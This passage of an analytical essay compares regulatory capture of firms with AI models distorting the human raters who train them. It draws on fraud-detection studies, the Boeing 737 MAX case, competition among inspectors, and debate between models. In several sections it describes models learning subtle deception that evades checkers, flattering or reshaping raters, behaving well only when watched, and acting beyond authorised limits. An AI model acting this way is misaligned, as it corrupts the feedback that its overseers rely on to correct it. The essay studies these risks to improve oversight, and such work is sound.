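| The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up improvements that the system could bring |
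| The person at each step, if the system leaves her development unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | Allows influence that pays immediately |
| One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every version of her, each of which must prefer the system to its absence | Often only doing nothing passes |

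The numbers alone aren't enough to make the choice. Carroll and colleagues keep the structure of Bob's example but change the story to a personal trainer who nudges a tired person to exercise, and the influence no longer looks sinister.

Developers face the same choice with the rater who liked cautious answers in her first week and found them evasive by her tenth. Using her first-week scores would guard against the model's influence on her, but it would also discard anything she had learned since, such as how to spot an invented statistic. Using her tenth-week scores would mean accepting whatever influence the model had had. Developers can check which week's scores were more accurate on factual questions, but they have to make a value judgement on questions of tone or advice.

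Collecting new ratings doesn't avoid the problem. Carroll and colleagues note that a person whose preferences have changed may ask for more of the same when the developer retrains the reward model.

### A test with raters followed over months

A developer can choose the time horizon over which a model is rewarded, which gives it an advantage over a state, but mainly against influence that lowers reward now and raises it later. To keep that advantage, the developer must also avoid selecting model versions by the ratings of people those versions have had months to change, and must keep long-term user loyalty out of the reward. That may be hard to sustain commercially, since customers want agents that can handle long projects and companies want users to return. A model that reasons about what its graders reward could also give up reward now for more later, even if training never reinforced doing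 so.

An experiment could measure how much the advantage is worth. Researchers would recruit new raters, have them score single answers out of ten for six months, and assign them at random to four groups:

1. The first group reads answers from a model trained on verified correctness.
2. The second reads answers from a model trained on one rating at a time.
3. The third works with several slightly different versions of the second group's model. Each month the researchers replace the versions that got the lowest scores with copies of the best, and each rater otherwise stays with the same version.
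4. The fourth faces the same selection, but raters move to a different version every month, so no version benefits from having softened its own raters.

Every month, all the raters would also score a hidden set of older answers whose accuracy the researchers know. The set should include cautious answers that are right and confident ones that are wrong. At the end, all the raters would read the first group's answers for two months and then repeat the test, which would show whether any change lasts. Because selection in the third group could favour versions that change people, the questions should be about harmless subjects.

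The number of raters matters more than the number of ratings because the question is whether a person has changed. Researchers need about 175 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. If 30% of raters drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 250 per group, or 1,000 across four groups. They should also check whether the raters who leave had been scoring differently from those who stay.

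If the second group starts marking down accurate, cautious answers more than the first does, then ordinary RLHF changes raters even without investment. If it gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the raters have learned something and the change is welcome. Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of investment, because only in the third can a version benefit later from a rater it has changed. If those two groups end up alike but both drift away from the first, shortening the horizon would do little to protect raters, and limiting how much of any one model's work each rater reads would probably protect them more.

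## Penalties: what deters a firm and what corrects a model

A firm that spends years cultivating a regulator risks prosecution and fines that a model does not face. These penalties can deter only influence that is illegal and that somebody might discover, so they give limited reason to expect firms to behave better than AI systems.

### What the law forbids

Most channels of capture are legal. With some restrictions, an American firm may lobby officials, give money to campaigns, pay for research and hire people who used to regulate it. It commits a crime if it bribes an official or knowingly deceives a regulator about something important. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) excludes bribes and private threats as less relevant in the United States. The experts interviewed for the study mostly described legal activities, such as influencing which issues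 policymakers discuss.

The inequality compares the gain from influence with its cost and expected penalty, and for most capture that penalty is therefore close to zero. Ethics rules can still make legal influence more expensive or easier to see, but fear of prosecution can deter only illegal influence.

### How much fraud comes to light

Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated their number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal, new auditors, journalists and investors examined these companies unusually closely. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and this scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, then the share of frauds normally detected equals the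 rate at which frauds emerged at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

The best estimate is that one-third of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The estimate varies with the type of misconduct, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued. The true share may be lower, because the extra scrutiny used to reveal hidden frauds probably missed some.

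The share detected also gives an estimate of how common fraud is:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught, given fraud).

If 3.3% of companies are committing a fraud that later comes to light, and a third of frauds come to light, then about 10% of companies are committing fraud. Dyck and colleagues also estimate that 10% of large public companies are committing fraud in an average year. Their estimate is based on allegations of misleading investors, which the companies settled before any verdict, so it doesn't measure how often firms deceive regulators.

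If the same detection rate did apply to regulators, only a penalty of more than three times the gain would deter a firm that is indifferent to risk and keeps its gains. At the low end of the interval, it would have to be more than four times the gain. Even that may not be enough, because the firm pays the fine but its managers decide whether to break the law. Dyck and colleagues point out that managers who own little stock in the firm may commit fraud even when the fraud costs the firm more than it brings in.

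Dyck, Morse and Zingales had earlier studied who exposes fraud. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), they read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees were the first to reveal 17% of the cases, industry regulators 13%, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, since some may have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst.

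This supports the argument that a firm's own people restrain it, though most frauds came to light in other ways. Of the employees publicly named as having exposed a fraud, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. Money seems to have encouraged employees to come forward. People who report fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of what it recovers, and such cases are especially common in health care, where employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

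Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Congress strengthened in 2002, had no detectable effect. Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, although the Enron scandal may have made them stricter anyway. This suggests that AI developers may have to pay somebody to look for problems, as well as letting raters report them without fear of losing work.

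### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers help certify their own planes. Congress mandated this arrangement, as Good Morning America explained in its coverage of the 737 MAX. Boeing employees therefore did some of the government's checks on Boeing's planes.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, an automated flight-control system that was new to the 737.

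Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its lack of transparency, and "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA" (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). According to Fortune (2020), the report's five main causes included the conflict of interest in deputising Boeing's employees and the company's influence over top FAA managers.

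The criminal case was much narrower. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS, and Boeing admitted it. *United States v. The Boeing Company*, from the US Department of Justice, gives the main steps in the case. The families' lawyer describes the door-plug accident in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

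| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the 737 MAX |
| October 2018 and March 2019 | Two planes crash |
| January 2021 | The department charges Boeing but agrees to defer prosecution for three years |
| January 2024 | A door plug comes off a 737 MAX in flight, two days before the agreement is due to expire |
| May 2024 | The department finds that Boeing has breached the agreement |
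| December 2024 | A judge rejects the guilty plea that the two sides had negotiated |
| May 2025 | The department agrees not to prosecute |
| November 2025 | The judge dismisses the charge |
| June 2026 | The families' challenge in the appeals court ends |

Boeing was charged almost four years after certification, and the case ended without a conviction more than nine years after certification. The first settlement included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total, and the rest was compensation for airlines and victims' families, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021). The 2025 agreement required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million fine, provide $444.5 million for the families, and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal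 Case* (2026).

Judge Reed O'Connor said that this deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no authority to reject it. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued a jury might have acquitted Boeing entirely. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* describes the latest payments to the families. In one civil case, a jury also awarded $29 million to a victim's family, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

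The criminal charge was for what this report calls fooling, because Boeing had misled the FAA about its plane. The FAA's deputising of Boeing employees and Boeing's influence over FAA managers are closer to shaping, and nobody was prosecuted for either. The threat of prosecution didn't reliably reform Boeing. The Justice Department found that the company had failed to set up a proper anti-fraud programme during the first agreement. But one case can't show how many other firms the threat deters.

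### Deterring a firm and altering a model

Nobody can fine a model, because it owns nothing, but its developer can retrain it, restrict what it may do or withdraw it. These measures can work even if the model doesn't fear them. A fine deters a firm only if its managers care about the consequences and think they may be caught. Retraining changes the parameters that produced the behaviour, whether or not the model has any notion of a penalty.

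Boeing's 2025 agreement combined a fine meant to deter with $455 million meant to change how the company works. But prosecutors can't directly change a company's habits and test the result, the way a developer can retrain a model and test it before release.

Deterrence has one advantage over retraining, which is that it can prevent misconduct nobody would have found. A firm doesn't know in advance which of its frauds will come to light, so a large enough penalty can discourage all of them. Retraining starts from faults somebody has found, and it removes others only if the model generalises from those examples.

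A developer can test whether retraining has reduced a model's broader tendency to mislead or only corrected particular answers. Suppose its staff have found 30 kinds of misleading answer. They can retrain the model on 20 of them and check whether the other 10 also become rarer. If they don't, the broader tendency is still in place. If they do, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, since the faults people found may be easier to remove than the ones they missed.

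Withdrawing a model is easier to undo than destroying a firm. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice, but by then the firm had collapsed. A developer can restore a withdrawn model if its suspicion proves wrong, so it can act on weaker evidence than a court needs. But withdrawal doesn't correct the ratings, so the next model trained on them will probably have the same fault.

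Deterrence and correction become harder to separate if a model can reason about how developers respond to misbehaviour. Such a model might behave well to avoid being retrained. Its good behaviour would then depend, like a firm's, on the expectation of being caught, and might stop wherever it judged that nobody was checking.

### Why penalties can reward concealment

A developer that penalises only the misbehaviour it detects takes the same risk as the software executive who paid for fewer error messages. The model may learn to hide misbehaviour before it learns to behave better if hiding it requires a smaller change.

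As before, let honest answers earn 0.6 on average. A misleading answer earns 1 if it passes and −f if somebody catches it, which happens with probability q. Its average reward is

(1 − q) − qf.

If checkers catch crude misleading answers 30% of the time and subtle ones 10% of the time, then with a penalty of f = 1, the crude answers earn an average reward of 0.4 and the subtle ones 0.8. Honest answers still earn 0.6. The penalty makes crude deception less rewarding than honesty, but subtle deception remains the most rewarding. As training shifts the model toward subtle deception, checkers catch fewer misleading answers, which the developer could mistake for success.

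Honest answers come out ahead only if f is greater than (0.4 − q)/q. The necessary penalty rises steeply as deception becomes harder to detect:

| Chance of catching a misleading answer | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 1% | 39 |

Very large penalties create another problem if checkers sometimes condemn honest answers. Let w be the chance that an honest answer receives the penalty by mistake, so that honest answers average 0.6 − wf. Honesty then pays better only if

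f × (q − w) > 0.4 − q.

If checkers catch 5% of misleading answers (q) and wrongly penalise 2% of honest ones (w), the penalty must exceed about 12, compared with about 7 if they never penalise honest answers. If they penalise honest answers as often as they catch misleading ones, no penalty is large enough. Better detection lowers the required penalty by catching more misleading answers and penalising fewer honest ones.

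Firms also have an incentive to hide what regulators punish. The law partly deals with this by making a cover-up a separate offence, but prosecutors still have to discover it. In training, a filter can have a similar effect without any intent to hide, as when the travel chatbot stopped inventing bookings and more often discouraged people from booking.

As a precaution, a developer can keep some checks out of the reward. Suppose two checkers each flag 10% of a model's answers, and the developer uses only the first checker's verdicts in training. If the first later flags 1% and the second still flags 8%, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first checker more than it has improved. The developer also has to avoid repeatedly using the second checker's verdicts to choose between versions of the model, since selection can have the same effect as reward.

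The health care figures also suggest that people disclose more when they are rewarded for it, and a developer might similarly reward a model for pointing out a flaw in its own answer. The reward would have to depend on confirming the flaw, since otherwise training would favour reporting flaws that don't exist.

### What the law asks of developers

The law can deter a developer, which has money to lose and managers who can fear a penalty, even though it can't deter a model. But the main legal measures on manipulative AI protect the people who use AI systems and do little for those who rate the systems' outputs in training.

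The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative and deceptive AI techniques since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when a technique distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The ban seems not to cover a flattering answer that leads a paid rater to score it too highly during training, because the rater rarely suffers significant harm and the system is usually still in development.

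American legal action also focuses on harm to users. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had used their chatbots. In September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but the commission's job is to protect consumers and competition. None of this appears to make a developer liable simply for training a model on ratings that the model has distorted.

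When users supply the ratings, they are both customers and raters. If a chatbot gets a user's approval by encouraging something harmful, she may have a legal claim over the harm, which gives the developer a reason to correct the training that led to it. Liability is a much weaker incentive when the harm is small and spread across many people. A user who has become slightly fonder of confident answers has little reason to sue, for much the same reason that Stigler's voters had little reason to study oil quotas.

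Developers sometimes act without waiting for a court. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI acted before the public could use the model, whereas Boeing's deception became a criminal matter only after two crashes.

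The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of a test result. But the tests had found the fault, and it is usually easier to establish that a model acted outside its authorised limits than that its raters' tastes gradually changed. The sycophantic GPT-4o update had passed the tests that OpenAI required, so OpenAI had no failed result to act on.

### When both kinds of capture occur together

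Developers also try to influence the officials who regulate them. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews on this with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. These counts partly reflect the method, because Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered.

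Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Some described companies' attempts to narrow the AI Act by raising the amount of computing power at which it treats a model as advanced. But most did not think American AI policy had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion while the debate over regulation continues.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) and call for treating the problem as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three AI summits and the AI Act negotiations. They found 249 instances, at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories.

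The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Identifying a mechanism also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently, chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms includes exaggerating what AI can do and complaining that rules are unfair, neither of which shows that any policy changed. The study is therefore better evidence of the variety of tactics than of how far they succeed, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

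Neither study considers whether models influence their raters. But a developer's influence over its regulator could make that problem harder to correct, because an independent regulator is one of the few sources of information that the developer doesn't control. Suppose raters miss a serious fault 20% of the time, and a regulator's own specialists also miss it 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both groups miss the fault 4% of the time. That rises to 20% if the developer persuades the regulator to rely on the developer's raters instead.

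This would resemble the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees. Prosecutors could charge Boeing because it had knowingly misled the FAA, but a developer whose model has misled its raters may sincerely tell a regulator that the model is safe. Fraud generally requires intent, so the regulator could receive false information without anyone having committed fraud.

A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing and paying specialists to score a random sample of the answers that the developer's raters had approved, much as engineering colleges re-checked pollution readings in Gujarat. The law could penalise the developer for a large gap between the two sets of scores, whether or not anyone had meant to mislead. The developer would then have a reason to look for faults that its raters had missed. But it would also have a reason to train its models to please the regulator's specialists, so the regulator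 would have to keep changing the specialists and the questions.

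## Rivals: who contradicts the firm and who contradicts the model

A regulator needs a mandate and a budget to look for a firm's mistakes, but a rival that loses money because of them already has a reason to look. A sweet maker that pays more for sugar because of an import quota can hire its own lobbyists. A competitor can send journalists the test results that a manufacturer left out. If such opponents do much to limit capture, it matters whether anyone plays a similar role in AI training.

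### How losers limit what winners take

Becker (1983) modelled this contest in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*. One group presses the government for a subsidy, another presses against the tax that pays for it, and the transfer depends on how much pressure each side exerts. Peltzman (1989) counts Becker's article among the main developments of the theory that Stigler began, in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*.

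Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, explain why the taxpayers have an advantage over the subsidised group. Taxes and subsidies distort what people do, which wastes some of the money, so losing a dollar in tax costs taxpayers more than a dollar, while receiving a dollar is worth less than a dollar to the subsidised group.

The waste usually grows faster than the transfer. If a transfer of G million dollars costs taxpayers G + G²/200 million, each extra dollar costs them 1 + G/100 dollars, which is $1.10 when the transfer is $10 million and $2 when it is $100 million. The more the industry takes, the harder taxpayers resist, until their resistance stops the transfer from growing. Becker concluded that political competition eliminates the most wasteful policies. Stigler's trucking evidence fits the claim that opponents resist, since states with many truck-owning farmers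 set looser weight limits despite the railroads' opposition.

Hillman and Ursprung cite work by Toke Aidt showing that Becker's conclusion follows only if every group, including the losers, is organised and active. Taxpayers are most tempted to stay passive when a policy is most wasteful, so wasteful policies can still win.

A standard model of political contests shows how much a firm gains when its opponents don't act together. Each side spends money, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If both sides spend whatever serves them best, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined stakes. Suppose a quota would give one firm $100 million and cost a million consumers $150 each, or $150 million in all. If the consumers acted as one, the firm would win 100/250 = 40% of the time. If each consumer decides alone how much to contribute, the group spends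 only as much as a single person with $150 at stake, because everyone hopes others will pay. The firm then wins more than 99.999% of the time.

Losers also have to notice the loss. Hillman and Ursprung repeat an example from the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a city favours its bus drivers by running nearly empty buses to create jobs for them, instead of raising their pay. The extra buses cost more than a pay rise, but taxpayers would object to a pay rise and rarely connect an empty bus with a favour to drivers.

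### When rivals compete to be lenient

Becker's two groups want opposite things. Rivalry can have the reverse effect when several checkers compete for business from the people they check.

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business, and many officials hoped that more competition would improve the ratings. B. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed where Fitch grew a lot and where it grew little.

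Ratings from the older agencies rose with Fitch's share. An increase of 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. The estimate fell to about one in nine, and became less certain, when Becker and Milbourn controlled for fixed differences between firms and for changes in their accounts. Ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe, but where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

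Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that rates strictly may lose a fee now, and recovers it only if its reputation brings enough profitable business later. They found little sign that Fitch had simply expanded in industries where ratings were already rising or defaults were hard to predict. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the result with other controls for differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and ratings. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that ratings from the two older agencies were higher after Fitch gained share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did.

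Vehicle inspections are a cleaner case. New York licenses private garages to test exhaust emissions and fixes the price, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage could lose years of repair work as a result. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.09 after controls for the car's age, mileage, make and model. Since 93% of cars passed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

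Bennett and colleagues had a good check for other explanations, such as dirtier cars happening to be in areas with fewer garages. Some garages test only their owner's fleet, such as a city's police cars, and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise when other garages were nearby.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, argue that the effect in New York was small, at one extra car in a hundred, because the city already had plenty of competition. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas they studied had only one. When a new firm entered, the chance that an older car passed at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, which halved rejections. The change was largest where there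 had been only one firm, and it began at least six months before the rival opened, apparently because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes. Measured air pollution in these areas rose by about 20%. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm or assigning drivers to stations.

Competition sometimes makes checkers less reliable, but Becker and Milbourn mention research which found that it improved the work of analysts who forecast company earnings. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, and the forecasts soon prove right or wrong. With bonds, the company that issues the bond pays for the rating, and the bond may not mature for twenty years. So competition seems to help when the checker's customers want the truth and quickly find out whether they got it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that wanted lenient ratings would get them more easily with more rating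 companies to choose from.

### Who opposes the model

In ordinary RLHF, the rater chooses between two answers, usually written by the same model, and neither includes criticism of the other. Any rivalry between them is more like that of two garages competing for a customer than that of a railroad and a truck owner contradicting each other before a regulator.

Comparing two answers also can't reveal a fault they share. A rater's general generosity doesn't affect which answer she chooses, because it favors both equally. The same is true of the appeal of a convincing error that appears in both.

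Such an error harms the users who later rely on the answer. They aren't present when the rater scores it, and like Becker's taxpayers after Aidt's correction, they are unlikely to organise.

A developer can create an opponent for its model more easily than a state can create one for a firm. It can train a second model to find the first one's faults and give it the full reward for each one, so nobody has to persuade a million users to contribute. Some American states similarly fund an advocate for electricity customers, but they can't produce a new advocate for every bill.

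### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this, called debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works like this:

1. A developer gives two models the same question and assigns them different answers.
2. They take turns to argue, and each can attack what the other has written.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either model, picks a winner.
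4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so each model gains from exposing the other's mistakes.

If one model claims that two medicines are safe together, the other can quote the warning on the leaflet. The judge then has to read only one sentence, and doesn't need to know any pharmacology. Supporters of this method hope that false claims are harder to defend than to attack.

How far an opponent has to succeed depends on how often it also discredits good answers. In the running example, raters accept 60% of honest answers and 80% of misleading ones. Suppose an opponent talks them out of a fraction e of the misleading answers they would have accepted, and a fraction w of the honest ones. Honest answers then score better on average if

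0.6(1 − w) > 0.8(1 − e), which means e > 0.25 + 0.75w.

For honest answers to come out ahead, an opponent that never discredits them has to expose more than 25% of the misleading ones. If it discredits 20% of honest answers, it has to expose more than 40% of the misleading ones. If it is equally good at attacking both, honest answers never catch up. Debate therefore works only if honest answers are easier to defend than misleading ones, however skilled the opponent is.

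The best-known early test found such an advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate and 60% without one. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

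The baselines of 60% and 48% are low because those judges had to answer questions about a story they had never seen. The experiment shows that debate can inform someone who lacks information, as many raters do, but not that it helps a rater who misjudges a text she has in front of her. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat advice from a single model, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

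Later results are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from one model. This is encouraging because many of those people already held strong views. But *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), by Andrea Wynn and colleagues, found that when models discussed a question without being assigned opposite sides, their answers sometimes got worse, because models abandoned correct answers to agree with the others. A model that has learned to agree in training makes a poor opponent unless it also gains something by disagreeing.

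Experiments on persuasion suggest that an unsure rater who hears from only one model can't count on the truth to sound more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for true or false answers in conversation. When people were unsure, models persuaded them as effectively of false answers as of true ones. Models had more trouble arguing for a falsehood when someone was already confident of the truth, but people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. These conversations had no opponent, so they don't show that debate fails, but they suggest that any advantage for honesty would have to come from the opponent.

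An opponent can also fail when a mistake is too well hidden. Suppose one step in a model's thousand-step argument is wrong. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the bad step, so the judge has only a bare denial to weigh against a detailed argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras design a form of debate to deal with it. They prove that it works under certain assumptions, including that the honest argument doesn't depend on a very large number of tiny uncertainties. Nobody has yet shown how often real questions meet that condition.

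### Developers who test each other's models

A rival developer has more reason to challenge a company's model, because it gains customers if the model proves faulty. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August.

Each company reported faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one set of tests for invented facts, although they also invented fewer. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. A company's own raters may have learned to like sycophancy, so it helps to have testers with different habits.

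Still, the two companies had agreed on the exercise, and each needed the other to relax its safeguards. A tester has reason to be tactful if it hopes to be invited back or fears what the other side will publish. The companies also tested finished models, which the ratings had already shaped, and neither examined the other's raters or reward models. The exercise could find the effects of distorted ratings without showing where the distortion came from.

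### Whether the checker is independent

Opponents and graders help only if they can notice what the others miss. That is doubtful when an AI grader comes from the same family as the model it scores, or was trained on much of the same text.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models compare their own summaries with summaries from other models and from people. The models tended to prefer their own, even when human judges found the quality equal. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger. Hiding an author's name works well with human raters, but it may do little to stop an AI grader from favouring writing it recognises as its own.

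Graders from different companies may not be independent either. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would make people's mistakes match more often too. But the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so choosing the most accurate grader may mean choosing one that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades.

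Human raters are less independent if they ask an AI system what to think. Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid 44 online workers to summarise research abstracts, and estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of them had used a language model. Summarising is more tedious than choosing between two answers, so the figure may not apply to rating. But if 40% of raters copied their verdicts from the same model, at least three members of a five-person panel would be copying it 32% of the time. In those cases the model would decide the majority verdict, and the developer would think all five opinions were human.

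Regulators face a similar problem when they recruit from industry. An official who spent twenty years at a bank may share its view of what is normal and overlook the same risks. She may also know where banks hide bad loans. An AI grader related to the model it grades could have the same advantage, since it may recognise that model's habits, but in Panickssery's experiments recognition was correlated with favouritism.

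The analogy fails in several places. The official may hope to return to banking, while the AI grader has no career to protect. The official must disclose her old employer, so critics know what bias to look for, but a rater who secretly pastes answers into a chatbot discloses nothing. Her colleagues probably come from different banks and argue with her, whereas a thousand copies of one grader agree with one another, so their shared mistakes never show up as disagreements that somebody might investigate. But a developer can measure the grader's favouritism precisely by giving it ten thousand answers of known quality, half of them from the grader's own model family, and no ministry can test a job applicant that way.

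### What competition for users rewards

Developers also compete publicly for approval. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, and companies advertise their positions on the leaderboard. The voters gain nothing from being right, and most cannot check a difficult answer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, described how companies took advantage of this. Some could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. A company could use that data to train models that Arena voters would like.

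Private testing produces a good score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version's score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct that error, because they measure the chosen version again. But choosing among 27 versions also favors versions that really do please voters more, and new votes wouldn't remove that advantage. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one it released.

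The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study, some of whose authors worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the same leaderboard. Whoever is right on the details, this is an example of Becker's mechanism, since a company that was losing from the arrangement had the skill and the motive to expose it. But the company was objecting to an unfair contest for votes. No competitor has an equally strong reason to object that voters like the wrong things, because all of them can profit from that.

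Competition probably rewards accuracy where users soon discover mistakes. A programmer whose code won't run can switch to another company's model the same afternoon, much as investors can drop an analyst whose forecasts fail. Users who ask whether to leave a partner, or whether an essay is any good, may never learn that the answer was poor, and many prefer a model that flatters them. With these users, a developer loses customers by being strict, as a garage in New York does. This comparison is an inference. If it holds, rivalry between developers will make models better at code faster than it makes them honest about essays.

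### Finding out whether an opponent helps

A good test would have to follow a model as it trains against an opponent, because a model trained against the same critic for months may learn to preempt the critic's objections. Most debate experiments end with the judge's verdict, so they can't show whether this happens.

Researchers could train copies of one model on human ratings under four conditions. In the first, raters see only the answer. In the second, they also see a neutral summary of the evidence. In the third, they see the answer and a critique by an opponent from the same family as the model, and in the fourth, the opponent comes from a different developer. The summary should be as long as the critiques, because extra information and reading time might help even without a critique. Every question needs an answer that specialists can verify but the raters can't.

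The researchers would then measure how often raters accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, at the start and after each round of training. They would need about 350 independent judgements of wrong answers in each condition to detect a drop from 40% to 30% in the share that raters accept.

An opponent restrains the model if raters in the third or fourth condition accept fewer wrong answers than raters in the second, without rejecting many more right ones, and if the gap lasts through later rounds. If the gap closes as training continues, the model has learned to beat its critic. If the unrelated opponent does much better than the related one, developers have a reason to exchange critics with their competitors.

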